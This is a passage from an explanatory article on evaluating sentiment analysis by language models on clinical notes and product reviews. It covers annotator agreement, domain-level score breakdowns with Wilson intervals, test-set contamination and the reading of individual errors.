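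Agreement among the five was slight, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19, where 1 is perfect agreement. All five chose the same answer for only 32 notes, and at least four did for 110. Nagoor and colleagues tested the models on these two sets and left out the other 190 notes, which are presumably the hardest.

They had far too few labels to train a model, so they made some automatically. A note from shortly after admission or shortly before death counted as negative, and a note from shortly before discharge to the patient's home counted as positive. This gave them 10,766 physicians' notes and 10,766 nursing notes. They used these notes to train ClinicalBERT, ClinicalT5 and SciFive, three language models pre-trained on medical text. They also tested the keyword list of Kennedy and colleagues and, in a separate experiment, two larger medical models with no further training. These were a 4-billion-parameter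 version of Google's MedGemma and the 13-billion-parameter PMC-LLaMA.

| Accuracy (%) | Labels to choose from | All five agreed | At least four agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained clinical models, physicians' notes | 2 | 82 | 76 |
| Trained clinical models, nursing notes | 2 | 71 | 68 |
| Keyword list, physicians' notes | 2 | 35 | 28 |
| Keyword list, nursing notes | 2 | 40 | 25 |
| MedGemma, zero-shot | 3 | 53 | 47 |
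| PMC-LLaMA, zero-shot | 3 | 10 | 18 |

It is tempting to conclude that specialised training beats a large model by 29 points, but the rows measure different things.

The trained models chose between two labels, improving and deteriorating, so random guessing would get half the notes right. The zero-shot models could also answer neutral, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing to a third and adds the class that clinicians find hardest to define. MedGemma's 53% is well above a third. PMC-LLaMA's 10% is so far below it that the model may often have failed to give a usable answer.

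The keyword list's 35% accuracy is also hard to interpret. If the list had labelled every note positive or negative, its F1 on the negative class could have been at most (2 × 0.35) / (2 × 0.35 + 0.65) = 0.52. The reported F1 was 0.63, so the list presumably left some notes unlabelled. It cannot classify a note with no keywords, or with equal numbers of good and bad ones, so many of its errors may be notes of this kind.

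The trained models were trained on thousands of labelled notes from the same hospital, while MedGemma and PMC-LLaMA were given only the instruction. ClinicalBERT and ClinicalT5 also had an advantage because their pre-training text came from MIMIC-III itself and may have included the test notes, though without labels. This advantage was probably small, since SciFive was pre-trained on published medical papers instead and scored about as well. The trained models also did well on 23 notes from a separate collection, about patients with confirmed or suspected COVID-19, which one consultant had labelled. Those trained on physicians' notes got 88% right, compared with 12% for the keyword list.

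The test sets are very small. Physicians wrote only 17 of the 32 unanimous notes, so 82% means 14 correct notes and 35% means 6. The 95% confidence interval for 14 out of 17 is about 59% to 94%, which overlaps with the interval for MedGemma's 53% on 32 notes, about 36% to 69%. A fair comparison would give MedGemma the same two labels and the same 17 notes, though detecting a moderate difference would take many more notes.

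The automatic labels matched the clinicians' labels for only 5 of 12 admission notes, compared with all 33 discharge notes on which at least four clinicians agreed and 9 of the 10 notes from before a death. Many of the mismatches involved patients who recovered within days, so their first-day notes were already hopeful. When Nagoor and colleagues removed patients with stays of up to six days from both the training and the test data, accuracy rose to 94% on the unanimous notes and 88% on the larger set. The gain comes partly from better training labels and partly from dropping difficult patients from the test.

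Martin-Loeches and Cai describe a related risk in labelling notes by the patient's later outcome. Notes from a patient's last days often mention comfort care, treatment limits and family meetings. A model can learn to associate these phrases with death and score well without learning to recognise a worsening patient before the doctors have given up hope. The warning applies to the training notes in the Nagoor study, which Martin-Loeches also worked on.

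### Large language models on psychiatric notes

In psychiatry, general models have beaten specialised ones in at least one test. *The Point of View of a Sentiment* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2024) used 39 sentences describing patients, each containing a word such as "compliant", "agitated" or "malingering". Ten physicians labelled each sentence by imagining they had written it and stating their attitude towards the patient. Ten people without medical training imagined being the patient reading it.

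On 15 new sentences, GPT-3.5 reached a macro F1 of 0.93 for the physicians' view, and Mistral-7B, a small open model, reached 0.93 for the patients' view. Both had a few example sentences in the prompt. The best fine-tuned models, versions of GatorTron pre-trained on more than two million clinical notes, scored 0.77 and 0.71.

This result only slightly weakens the idea that a model needs hospital text to interpret hospital text. With 15 sentences, one answer changes accuracy by almost seven points, and GatorTron had at most about 27 labelled sentences to learn the task from, which is very few for fine-tuning. The question was also easier for a general model, because a writer's attitude towards a patient is a matter of approval or disapproval, which is close to ordinary sentiment. Outlook requires a medical judgement, and it can be terrible even when the writer is kind about the patient.

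In *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry*, the same team (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2026) later had Mistral label sentences in the emergency notes of 29,005 psychiatric patients, from the patient's point of view. Before the team relied on the labels, a physician and a non-physician checked 30 sentences for each one. Despite its earlier near-perfect score on 15 sentences, Mistral often confused neutral sentences with positive ones in these ordinary notes, and the team kept only its negative labels for the analysis.

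The most recent test, from September 2026, gave much lower scores. *Temporal Analysis of Patient-Centered Sentiment in Clinical Notes* (Morsy, Peters and colleagues, 2026) used discharge documents of patients with mental illness from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database. Two annotators, one with clinical expertise and one without, judged how 165 notes would affect a patient who read them. The 144 notes they agreed on became the test set.

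| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, asked for the patient's view | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, asked for the patient's view | 0.33 |
| Mistral-7B, asked for the physician's view | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek-7B, asked for the general sentiment | 0.26 |
| Llama-3-8B, best of three prompts | 0.25 |
| VADER word list | 0.23 |
| Clinical keyword list (Kennedy and colleagues) | 0.21 |

A program that always answered "neutral" would have a macro F1 of about 0.25, because 60% of the notes were neutral. Only Mistral's general prompt, at 0.34, and the DeepSeek and Mistral prompts that asked for a particular point of view scored clearly higher. The clinical keyword list scored lowest, unsurprisingly, because its makers wanted to measure clinicians' sentiment, not patients' feelings. The scores are also unstable because the positive class makes up a third of the macro F1, but only 7 of the 165 notes were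 positive.

The wording of the question strongly affected the labels. DeepSeek labeled 12 of 16,447 notes positive when Morsy and colleagues asked for the general sentiment, and 7,101 of the same notes positive when they asked how a patient would feel. If a user asks only for "sentiment", the answer depends on which meaning the model applies.

The language models in these 2026 studies are all small, and the largest, PMC-LLaMA, has 13 billion parameters. Patient confidentiality is one likely reason, since a hospital can run a small model on its own computers. The strongest models of 2026 could do much better on the same notes, but users would still need to specify whose view they want.

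### Is there one right answer?

Agreement among five experienced clinicians had a kappa of 0.19, so these notes may not have correct labels. Other teams have found much higher agreement on clinical text, as the table shows. The studies use different versions of the statistic, but all correct for chance.

| Study | What the annotators read | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holderness and colleagues | Sentences about one area of life | Attitude to prognosis | 0.77 |
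| Kennedy and colleagues | 100 excerpts from intensive-care notes | Positive or negative, on five levels | 0.76 |
| Morsy and colleagues | 165 discharge documents | Effect on a patient reading them | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Holderness and colleagues | Sentences that could cover several areas | Attitude to prognosis in each area | 0.69 |
| Valentine and colleagues | 39 sentences with loaded words | Attitude to the patient, or the patient's reaction | 0.32 |
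| Nagoor and colleagues | 300 whole notes | Whether the writer thought the patient was improving | 0.19 |

Annotators can therefore label medical text consistently. Their agreement was high when they had a short passage and a narrow question, and lowest when they had to sum up a whole note.

Nagoor and colleagues' question has a right answer in principle, because the writer of the note either thought the patient was improving or did not, and someone could have asked on the same day. The annotators had only the note, written years earlier by a stranger about a patient they never saw, so their disagreement may just mean that the note left out the writer's opinion. The answers of the most similar pairs of annotators correlated at 0.48 to 0.66 for notes from just before a death, when the outlook is hard to miss, and at only 0.32 to 0.39 for other notes, which fits this explanation.

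In many cases, though, the writer may not have had a single opinion. An intensive-care patient's lungs can improve while the kidneys fail. One annotator might give more weight to the lungs and another to the kidneys, and neither would be misreading the note. The passages the annotators marked are consistent with this. Even for the 32 unanimous notes, the wording of two annotators' passages overlapped by an average of only 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they had often reached the same answer from different parts of the note.

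As with a laptop that has a superb battery and a poor keyboard, the solution is to label each aspect separately. Holderness and colleagues had annotators label each area of a patient's life, so a sentence about someone who struggles at work but has a good relationship can be negative for work and positive for relationships. The annotators' high agreement suggests that much of the disagreement over whole notes would disappear if annotators judged one organ or problem at a time. Nobody has yet tested this on Nagoor and colleagues' 300 notes.

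In the study of 39 psychiatric sentences, most of the disagreement was between individuals with the same role and instructions, so differences in point of view explain only part of it. The majority of physicians and the majority of non-physicians chose different labels for eight sentences, but agreement was just as low within each group (0.32 among physicians and 0.35 among non-physicians) as among all 20 people together. People disagreed most about "neutral" because they differ about how strong a remark must be before it counts as praise or criticism.

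Another option is to replace sentiment with an estimate that can be checked later. *Paging Dr. GPT* (2025) takes a step in this direction by asking a language model to read a discharge note and estimate the patient's risk of death, risk of readmission and overall health. Martin-Loeches and Cai want a model to estimate, from a patient's note alone, the probability that the patient will get worse within a fixed period such as 6 or 12 hours. They would compare that with an estimate from the patient's measurements and alert the staff when the two differ widely.

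A prediction of this kind can be right or wrong, so annotators don't need to agree on it. But it doesn't measure the note's sentiment. If a doctor writes a hopeful note about a patient who dies that night, the correct sentiment label is still positive.

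## What a score breakdown by domain can show

A domain breakdown reports a benchmark result separately for each domain, and claims that a model fails on some kind of text usually start from one. In the 2023 ChatGPT test, accuracy in classifying sentiment toward a given aspect was 60% for books and 70% for clothing. This ten-point gap could reflect a weakness on books, but it could also come from chance, harder sentences, or product reviews that the model had already seen in training. Differences in label mix, text length, or annotation rules could also produce it.

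### Thirty sentences per domain

Wang and colleagues published the accuracies without confidence intervals or significance tests. The intervals, tests and sample sizes below are new calculations from their figures.

ChatGPT judged 18 of the 30 book sentences correctly. A confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit such a result. For right-or-wrong answers on 15 to 100 items, Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends the Wilson interval after comparing many methods in simulations. If p is the observed accuracy, n the number of items and k = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

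( p + k²/2n ± k √( p(1 − p)/n + k²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + k²/n ).

The simpler textbook interval, p ± k √(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small samples. For devices, where ChatGPT got 29 of 30 right, the interval's upper limit would be 103%. Bootstrap intervals, which researchers calculate by resampling their data, were too narrow in nearly all of Arawjo's simulations.

| Domain | Correct out of 30 | Accuracy | 95% Wilson interval |
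|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 18 | 60% | 42% to 75% |
| Clothing | 21 | 70% | 52% to 83% |
| Laptops | 22 | 73% | 56% to 86% |
| COVID-19 tweets | 23 | 77% | 59% to 88% |
| Devices | 29 | 97% | 83% to 99% |

The intervals for books and clothing overlap almost completely. Pooling similar domains gives a more sensitive test. ChatGPT got 72 of the 90 sentences about laptops, clothing and devices right, or 80%. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error:

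z = (0.80 − 0.60) / √( 0.75 × 0.25 × (1/90 + 1/30) ) ≈ 2.2.

Accuracy on all 120 sentences together is 0.75. The gap between products and books passes the conventional significance threshold, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction, which chance alone produces about 5% of the time.

The evidence for a gap between products and books depends on the device sentences, an unusually easy set that a BERT model trained on that domain classified perfectly. On laptops and clothing alone, ChatGPT got 43 of 60 right (72%), and z falls to about 1.1, so the gap is no longer statistically significant.

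Books also had the lowest accuracy of the ten domains, and singling out the lowest score after seeing the results raises the risk of a false alarm. A simple correction for ten comparisons would require a z of about 2.8 for significance. A chi-squared test avoids the problem by testing whether the ten accuracies vary more than expected by chance. The variation is barely significant (p ≈ 0.03), and it is not significant when devices are excluded (p ≈ 0.2).

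None of this means that ChatGPT was as good on books as on clothing. The test was too small to tell. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 70%, a researcher needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.70 − 0.60)² ≈ 350

sentences in each domain. With 30, the chance is about 13%. Detecting a five-point difference, 60% against 65%, would take nearly 1,500 per domain.

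The formula assumes that the items are independent, but answers about different aspects of the same review are related. If m is the average number of aspects per review and r is the correlation between answers within a review, the required number of aspects grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)r. Book reviews in Luo and colleagues' collection average 2.5 aspects, so a correlation of 0.3 would raise the required number from 350 to about 510.

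Comparing two models on the same sentences needs a different test, because both face the same easy and hard items. McNemar's test uses only the sentences that one model got right and the other got wrong. BERT trained on book reviews got about 21 of the 30 book sentences right, three more than ChatGPT. The evidence for a difference would be strongest if BERT also got all 18 of ChatGPT's correct sentences right, leaving three that only BERT got right and none that only ChatGPT did. Even then, the version of the test that Arawjo recommends for small samples gives p ≈ 0.13, so ChatGPT's 11-point deficit against this supervised baseline is not significant however the errors were distributed.

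### A hard domain or a real shift?

Some domains are harder for every model, including one trained on them. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate this difficulty from the effect of changing domain with two measures. The source drop is the fall from a model's score on its own training domain to its score on the new one. The target drop is the gap between that new score and the score of a model trained on the new domain. They differ by the difference in difficulty:

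source drop = target drop + (score within the source domain − score within the target domain).

In the ChatGPT test, BERT trained on laptop reviews got 77.8% of the laptop sentences right. The table shows its scores when Wang and colleagues tested it on other domains.

| Tested on | BERT trained on laptops (%) | BERT trained on this domain (%) | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 57.8 | 71.1 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
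| Clothing | 76.7 | 80.0 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| COVID-19 tweets | 50.0 | 61.1 | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| Financial headlines | 74.4 | 82.2 | 3.3 | 7.8 |

Tweets have the largest source drop, at 28 points, but more than half of it comes from tweets being hard even for a model trained on them. The target drop is slightly larger for books than for tweets. On headlines, BERT lost only three points because headlines are easier than laptop reviews, which partly offset an eight-point loss from the change of domain. These drops come from the same 30-sentence samples, so they are more useful for illustrating the method than for ranking the domains.

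Calderon and colleagues applied the two measures to more than 14,000 domain shifts, across 21 models and seven tasks. One task was classifying reviews of appliances, beauty products, books, games, software and airlines. Changing the domain had much less effect on large language models than on fine-tuned models. They tested the large models on three domains per task, with four worked examples in the prompt from either the test domain or another one.

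| F1 points lost in the worst case | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-text sentiment, GPT-3.5 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Whole-text sentiment, best fine-tuned model | 9.6 | 10.2 |
| Aspect-based sentiment, GPT-3.5 | 37.0 | 2.4 |
| Aspect-based sentiment, best fine-tuned model | 35.3 | 32.4 |

On aspect-based sentiment, the fine-tuned model and GPT-3.5 each lost more than 35 points in the worst case. Training on the new domain would have removed nearly all of the fine-tuned model's loss. Examples from the new domain would have raised GPT-3.5's score by at most 2.4 points. GPT-3.5 scored lower mostly because some domains were harder for it, whichever examples it was given.

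However, the target drop can miss a shift between a model's pre-training data and the target domain. GPT-3.5 was given only four examples in a prompt in this experiment. If a model saw few hospital notes in pre-training, it may do badly on them with any four examples, and its target drop would then be close to zero. A fair ceiling therefore requires a separate model trained on many labelled texts from the domain.

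In the ChatGPT test, BERT models trained on each domain provide a ceiling for comparison. ChatGPT was 13.3 points less accurate on books than on laptops, while the BERT models were 6.7 points less accurate on books. The difference between these gaps is 6.7 points, or two sentences out of 30, which the books' difficulty for a trained model does not explain.

### Label proportions and text length

The device sentences were probably easy because ChatGPT never had to recognise a neutral aspect in them. Its macro F1 (98.89) was higher than its accuracy (96.67), which is odd for a model that made one mistake. Both scores fit exactly if the sample contained 23 positive aspects, 7 negative ones and no neutral ones, and ChatGPT called one positive aspect neutral.

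Differences in label proportions can by themselves create a large gap in accuracy between domains. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of positive texts, 90% of negative texts and 50% of neutral texts in every domain. Its accuracy would be 90% on a set with no neutral texts, but 0.35 × 90 + 0.65 × 50 = 64% on the COVID-19 tweets, where about 65% of the labels are neutral. To remove this effect, a researcher can report recall for each label, average the recalls with equal weight, or sample the same number of texts for each label in each domain.

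Krugmann and Hartmann (2024), in *Sentiment Analysis in the Age of Generative AI*, gave three language models, now several generations old, whole texts from 20 datasets and no worked examples. Sixteen of the datasets had only positive and negative texts, in equal numbers. Seven of those sixteen came from Amazon, including the four in the table below. The totals imply 200 reviews in each of these four. The BERT row gives previously published scores for fine-tuned models.

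| Accuracy (%) | Books | DVDs | Electronics | Household goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 89.3 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 85.0 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 93.0 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 91.5 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4 | 96.5 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 95.0 |

This breakdown is much more informative than the one from the ChatGPT test. GPT-3.5 scored 6.3 points lower on books than on the other three sets together (z ≈ 2.6). The label mix cannot explain this gap, and BERT did not score lower on books than on the other products. GPT-3.5 therefore apparently had a real weakness on book reviews, even when given the whole review. GPT-4 showed no such weakness. It scored about two points higher on books than on the rest, a difference well within chance.

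Part of GPT-3.5's weakness may come from how Krugmann and Hartmann scored its answers. Contrary to the instruction, it answered "neutral" for 2.7% of the texts. They counted these answers as wrong, and these made up more than a fifth of its errors. The published figures do not show how many were for book reviews.

Krugmann and Hartmann then used logistic regression on 7,096 classified texts to find which text features went with wrong answers. The results are odds ratios, where a value below 1 means a correct answer is less likely.

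| Odds ratio for a correct answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet instead of a review | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Three labels instead of two | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| One sentence instead of several | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| More long words (on a logarithmic scale) | 1.08 | 1.14 | 1.12 |

An accuracy of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. For a tweet, GPT-3.5's odds would fall to 9 × 0.34, or about 3 to 1, which is an accuracy of 75%. For a single sentence with three possible labels, they would fall to 9 × 0.46 × 0.86, or about 3.6 to 1, which is 78%. ChatGPT's average accuracy in the ten-domain test was also 78%, and that test used single sentences and three labels in most domains. Comparing that average with an accuracy of 90% on whole Amazon reviews would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of domain.

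The single-sentence effect is only marginally significant for GPT-3.5 (p < 0.1), while the other effects in the table are significant for all three models. Word count made no clear difference after Krugmann and Hartmann controlled for the other features. Their regression compares tweets with all reviews together, so it cannot isolate the effect of books.

Length has a different effect when a model must list every opinion. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Fine-grained Sentiment Understanding from Large Language Models*, asked three models to name each thing a reviewer judged, state the sentiment and give reasons. Human ratings of the answers fell as reviews got longer, most sharply for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Both results can hold because extra sentences give a model more evidence for one overall label but also more opinions to find. Because book reviews are much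 longer than clothing reviews, their length should help a model in whole-review classification and hurt it in extraction. A researcher can test this by comparing book and clothing reviews of similar length.

### Annotation rules and annotation quality

If annotators make mistakes, even a perfect model loses points. Suppose a model chooses between two labels and classifies 90% of texts correctly in each of two domains, but annotators mislabelled 5% of the texts in one domain and 15% in the other. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', the measured accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% in the first domain and 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.15 = 78% in the second. The eight-point gap comes entirely from the difference in annotation errors.

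Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, measured how much the choice of annotator can change a result. Crowdworkers, students, an expert and Google's Gemma 3 model labelled the same 1,000 German restaurant sentences. The researchers trained models on each set of labels and tested them all on the same 924 sentences, labelled by two experts. In the easier task, a model chose a category, such as food or service, and a sentiment. In the harder one, it also had to copy the exact phrase the opinion was about.

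| Source of the training labels | Category task, LLaMA 3.1 (F1) | Phrase task, LLaMA 3.1 (F1) | Phrase task, T5 with several prompts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 85.64 | 65.46 | 51.29 |
| Students | 85.71 | 69.33 | 56.83 |
| Gemma 3 | 84.85 | 66.24 | 60.65 |
| Expert | 86.39 | 71.47 | 64.01 |

It barely mattered who labeled the training data when the model only had to choose a category, but when it had to copy a phrase from the text, using an expert's labels instead of crowdworkers' raised the score by 6 points for LLaMA and almost 13 for the smaller T5 model. Poor training labels can therefore lower a supervised baseline by several points, which would make its domain look harder than it is. The risk is greatest in extraction, where annotators must also agree on the words.

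The two experts' agreement on the test sentences gives a rough ceiling for model scores. Before they settled their differences, their labels matched with an F1 of 87.2 on categories and 72.2 on phrases. The best models scored 86.4 on categories and 71.5 on phrases. In both tasks, the models matched the final labels about as closely as the experts had matched each other, so the lower phrase score does not by itself mean the models did poorly on phrases. The ceiling is rough because the final labels came from discussion and can be better than either expert's first attempt.

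Agreement also depends on the annotation rules. On the phrase task, the experts' agreement rose from 63.3 in the first batch of sentences to 77.0 in the last, as they clarified which job titles and general expressions counted as aspects. Two students misread the instructions and marked as neutral every category that a sentence did not mention. A low agreement figure for books or clinical notes could therefore reflect difficult text, vague instructions or a few annotators who misunderstood them. High agreement doesn't guarantee good training labels either. Gemma 3's labels had an agreement of 90.2 across five runs, but models trained on them mostly did worse than those trained on the expert's labels.

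A large gap between a general model and a fine-tuned one can be a sign of unusual labelling rules. *Large-Scale Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Reasoning-Infused LLMs* compares GPT-4o with an 8-billion-parameter model that the data company Snowflake tuned on 17 public datasets and synthetic examples. On restaurant reviews, the tuned model scored 88.2% and GPT-4o 87.2%. On FABSA, a collection of user reviews, the tuned model scored 96.6% and GPT-4o only 77.4%. GPT-4o is familiar with user reviews, so unfamiliar text is unlikely to explain the gap. Llama 3.2, an untuned model with only 3 billion parameters, also reached 91.3% on FABSA. A much weaker model could outscore GPT-4o if its answers happened to match the annotators' choices, for example because it rarely answered "neutral". The Snowflake researchers found that "neutral" is the label used least consistently across datasets, because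 annotators differ on weak or ambiguous remarks.

To separate the effects of annotation and domain, a researcher can have the same people label samples from both domains under one set of rules and then score the model again. The book and clothing reviews from Luo and colleagues already share labeling rules, so BART's ten-point gap between them is stronger evidence of a domain effect than any gap between datasets with different rules.

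### Test reviews that the model has already seen

Contamination can create a false domain gap if it raises a model's scores more in one domain than in another. Popular datasets of restaurant and laptop reviews have been online since 2014, so a model may have memorised their labels and look weak on books by comparison. Wang and colleagues acknowledge they could not tell whether ChatGPT had been trained on their test sets.

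Review sites print the star rating next to the text, so a model could learn a test review's overall sentiment from the original page, even if nobody ever posted the dataset. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) gives a well-known set of IMDB film reviews as an example of test data built from web pages. Labels for the sentiment towards each aspect are less likely to leak this way, since review sites rarely print them.

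Evidence of contamination varies between datasets. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* searched one large web collection for the test questions of GLUE, a set of language tests, and found from under 2% to over 50% of them, depending on the test. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) searched four training collections for 82 datasets and did not find 67 of them. Such searches look for exact copies, so they miss reformatted reviews. Newer tools such as *Infini-gram mini* (2025) allow larger word-for-word searches of web crawls, including one from 2025. No such tool covers OpenAI's unpublished training text.

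Recent papers have examined the leakage of data similar to reviews into language models. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026) cites evidence that models from Meta and OpenAI memorised MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings. *Benchmark Leakage Trap* (2026) simulates leaks and measures their effect on recommendations, using MovieLens and Amazon's book data. Both papers study recommendation, and memorising a table of ratings is different from memorising the wording of reviews. They are a reason to check the sentiment datasets for leaks, but they don't show that those datasets leaked.

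An outsider can check for memorisation most directly by comparing a model's results on texts from before and after the end of its training data. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models for studying memorisation, draws on earlier findings that language models do better on datasets released before that date. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the end of the training data for the ChatGPT version in the 2023 test. Five of the ten datasets date from 2014 or earlier, and five from 2022.

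| Average accuracy (%) | Five datasets from 2014 or earlier | Five datasets from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 79.3 | 76.0 |
| BERT trained on each domain | 79.1 | 76.4 |

ChatGPT scored 3.3 points higher on the older datasets, but BERT, which had not seen the test labels, also scored 2.7 points higher on them. The comparison therefore gives no sign that leaked labels helped ChatGPT. A moderate effect is still possible, because with 150 sentences in each group the uncertainty in ChatGPT's gap is about nine points either way. Some reviews in the 2022 datasets were written earlier, so ChatGPT may have read their text without the aspect labels.

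Krugmann and Hartmann made a similar comparison with a set of Amazon headphone reviews from 2022. The three language models scored one to two points lower on these than on the old electronics reviews. SiEBERT, a smaller model fine-tuned on many review datasets, scored 100% on the old reviews and 93% on the new ones. Its perfect score may mean that some of the old reviews were in its training data, although headphone reviews may also be harder. The comparison is less reliable for Llama 2, whose pre-training data ran to September 2022 and so may include some of the headphone reviews.

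Another check is to show a model the start of a test text and see whether it can reproduce the rest word for word. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) did this with the first 150 words of public student essays and compared the results with continuations of newly generated essays that no model could have seen. None of the 22 combinations of model and essay collection crossed the threshold for memorisation, but the researchers call such probes weak detectors and do not treat the result as proof. Their probe needed essays of at least 220 words. The book reviews of Luo and colleagues average 109 words and punctuation marks, so most would be too short.

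### A checklist for reporting results by domain

- Give the number of correct answers and the number of texts in each domain, with a Wilson interval. Mark small samples clearly. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026), a planned translation test, bases its headline scores on 180 items and treats groups of about nine only as hints about where a system struggles.
- State how many comparisons you made, and correct for them. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine language models and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours were not significant after such a correction.
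- Test a baseline trained on each domain on the same texts, and say who labelled its training data.
- Report the label proportions and the recall for each label beside the accuracy.
- Give the average text length, and say whether the model saw a sentence or the whole text.
- Describe the annotation rules and report agreement, using the same measure in every domain.
- Give the model version, the end date of its training data, and the dates of both the texts and their labels.
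- Count refusals and answers outside the permitted labels separately from wrong sentiments.
- If a language model decides which near misses to accept, have people check a random sample and correct the scores for its bias. Arawjo found that high agreement between such a judge and human raters does not prevent false findings.
- Publish the answer to every item, so that others can run paired tests and read the errors.

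## What reading individual errors can show

A domain breakdown can show that a model does worse on book reviews, but not why. Researchers look for the causes through case analysis, which means reading individual errors closely. Wang and colleagues based their 2023 explanation of ChatGPT's trouble with books and medicine on case analysis, but they published only four cases.

### The four published cases

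Wang and colleagues showed two examples from book reviews and two from the COVID-19 tweets. In each domain, one example involved judging the sentiment toward a given aspect and the other involved end-to-end extraction.

The researchers used the book cases to illustrate ChatGPT's difficulty with unusual expressions and plot descriptions. In the extraction case, ChatGPT returned the pair "(chapter creations, negative)". The researchers considered this answer reasonable, but it counted as an error because the annotators had not marked it. On the tweets, ChatGPT correctly judged the sentiment toward the given aspect but failed at extraction, which matches its scores on those two tasks.

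Four chosen cases cannot show how often an error occurs. ChatGPT misjudged 12 of the 30 book sentences in the classification test, and one example covers only one of those errors. The cases also cannot show that plot description caused an error, because the 18 sentences that ChatGPT judged correctly may contain just as much plot. Researchers also tend to publish clear examples, and the cause that an example illustrates may not explain any other error.

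Wang and colleagues call missing annotations like the one for "chapter creations" an important reason for the low extraction scores. Using the counts worked out earlier from their published scores, deleting the five or so reasonable extra pairs for books raises F1 only from 21.9 to 23.5, and deleting about 21 extra pairs for the COVID-19 tweets raises it from 3.9 to 4.9. The published example is genuine, but missing annotations explain very little of the low scores in these two domains.

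### Reading a fair sample

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 book sentences wrong. To find out whether plot description caused the errors, a researcher should draw perhaps 100 of them at random, because choosing the interesting ones would bias the count.

The researcher should also draw 100 correct answers, mix the two sets, and hide the model's answers from the readers. The readers then mark which sentences contain plot description. Suppose they find it in 60 of the wrong answers and 30 of the right ones. Scaled up to all 1,000 sentences, this gives:

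| | Wrong | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with plot description | 120 | 240 | 33% |
| Other sentences | 80 | 560 | 12.5% |

Plot description appeared in 120 of the 200 errors (60%), but 45 of the 360 sentences containing it would still be wrong if they had the same error rate as the others. It therefore accounts for at most about 75 errors, or 38%, unless the sentences also differ in some other way that masks part of its effect. Reading only the errors would overstate its role. If the readers had also found plot description in 60 of the 100 right answers, the error rate would be 20% with or without it, and there would be no sign that plot mattered.

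Two people should sort the errors independently, because one reader's categories may be private habits. With two readers, the formula for kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases they sorted the same way and p_e is the share expected by chance. Suppose one reader sorts 100 errors into three categories as 50, 20 and 30, the other sorts them as 60, 10 and 30, and they agree on 75. Then p_e = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.41, and κ = 0.34 / 0.59 = 0.58. That is moderate agreement, and the readers should probably define the categories better before anyone relies on the counts.

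People reading the errors should keep the cases they disagree about. In *Computational Analysis of Character Development in Holocaust Testimonies* (2024), three annotators marked whether passages described Jewish religious practice or belief. At least two of them read 833 of the passages, and their agreement was 0.74 on a scale similar to kappa. When only two had read a passage and they disagreed, the researchers discarded it. That is sensible when building training data, but in an error analysis the disagreement may explain the error, because it suggests that the text has no single right label.

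The counts also have sampling error. If 30 of 100 randomly drawn errors have a certain cause, the 95% Wilson interval for that cause's share of all errors runs from 22% to 40%.

### Model errors, label errors and different rules

An answer marked wrong on a benchmark shows only that the model and the annotators disagreed. Either may be mistaken, or they may have followed different rules.

ChatGPT made a clear error on one of the laptop sentences in its test. The writer had replaced a hard drive with a Samsung drive and highly recommended the Samsung. The annotators marked "hard drive" as neutral, and ChatGPT got it wrong. Another laptop owner was satisfied with "the performance that the computer has supplied". ChatGPT extracted "computer performance", which exact matching could not accept because the phrase does not occur in the sentence. Here ChatGPT identified the opinion but did not follow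 the rule of copying words from the text.

In a collection of film reviews studied in *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?* (Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues, 2026), annotators gave "Shrewd feminist fairy tale" a slightly negative average score. OpenAI's GPT-4o called it positive, as most readers probably would, so the human label is probably wrong.

Readers can separate these cases by relabelling each text without seeing the model's or the annotators' label. If they agree with the annotators, the model was wrong. If they agree with the model, they then read the annotation guidelines and label the text again. If they switch to the annotators' label, the model and the annotators were following different rules. If they don't, the original label was probably a mistake. If the readers disagree with each other, the text is ambiguous and is counted separately.

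A single error rate is a poor guide to what to do, because different kinds of error need different remedies. Better training might fix a model error, but only correcting the dataset fixes a bad label. If the labeling rules differ, someone has to tell the model what they are.

### Changing one thing in the text

Even a careful count shows only that a feature and an error occur together. To test whether the feature caused the error, a researcher can change only that feature and run the model again.

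Here is an invented review whose writer plainly liked the book:

> Ines buries her sister in chapter two and loses the farm in chapter nine. I bought the paperback at an airport. The dialogue is sharp, and I finished it in two sittings.

Suppose a model calls the review negative. The correct answer is positive for the original and for each of these edited versions.

| Edit | If the answer changes to positive |
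|---|---|
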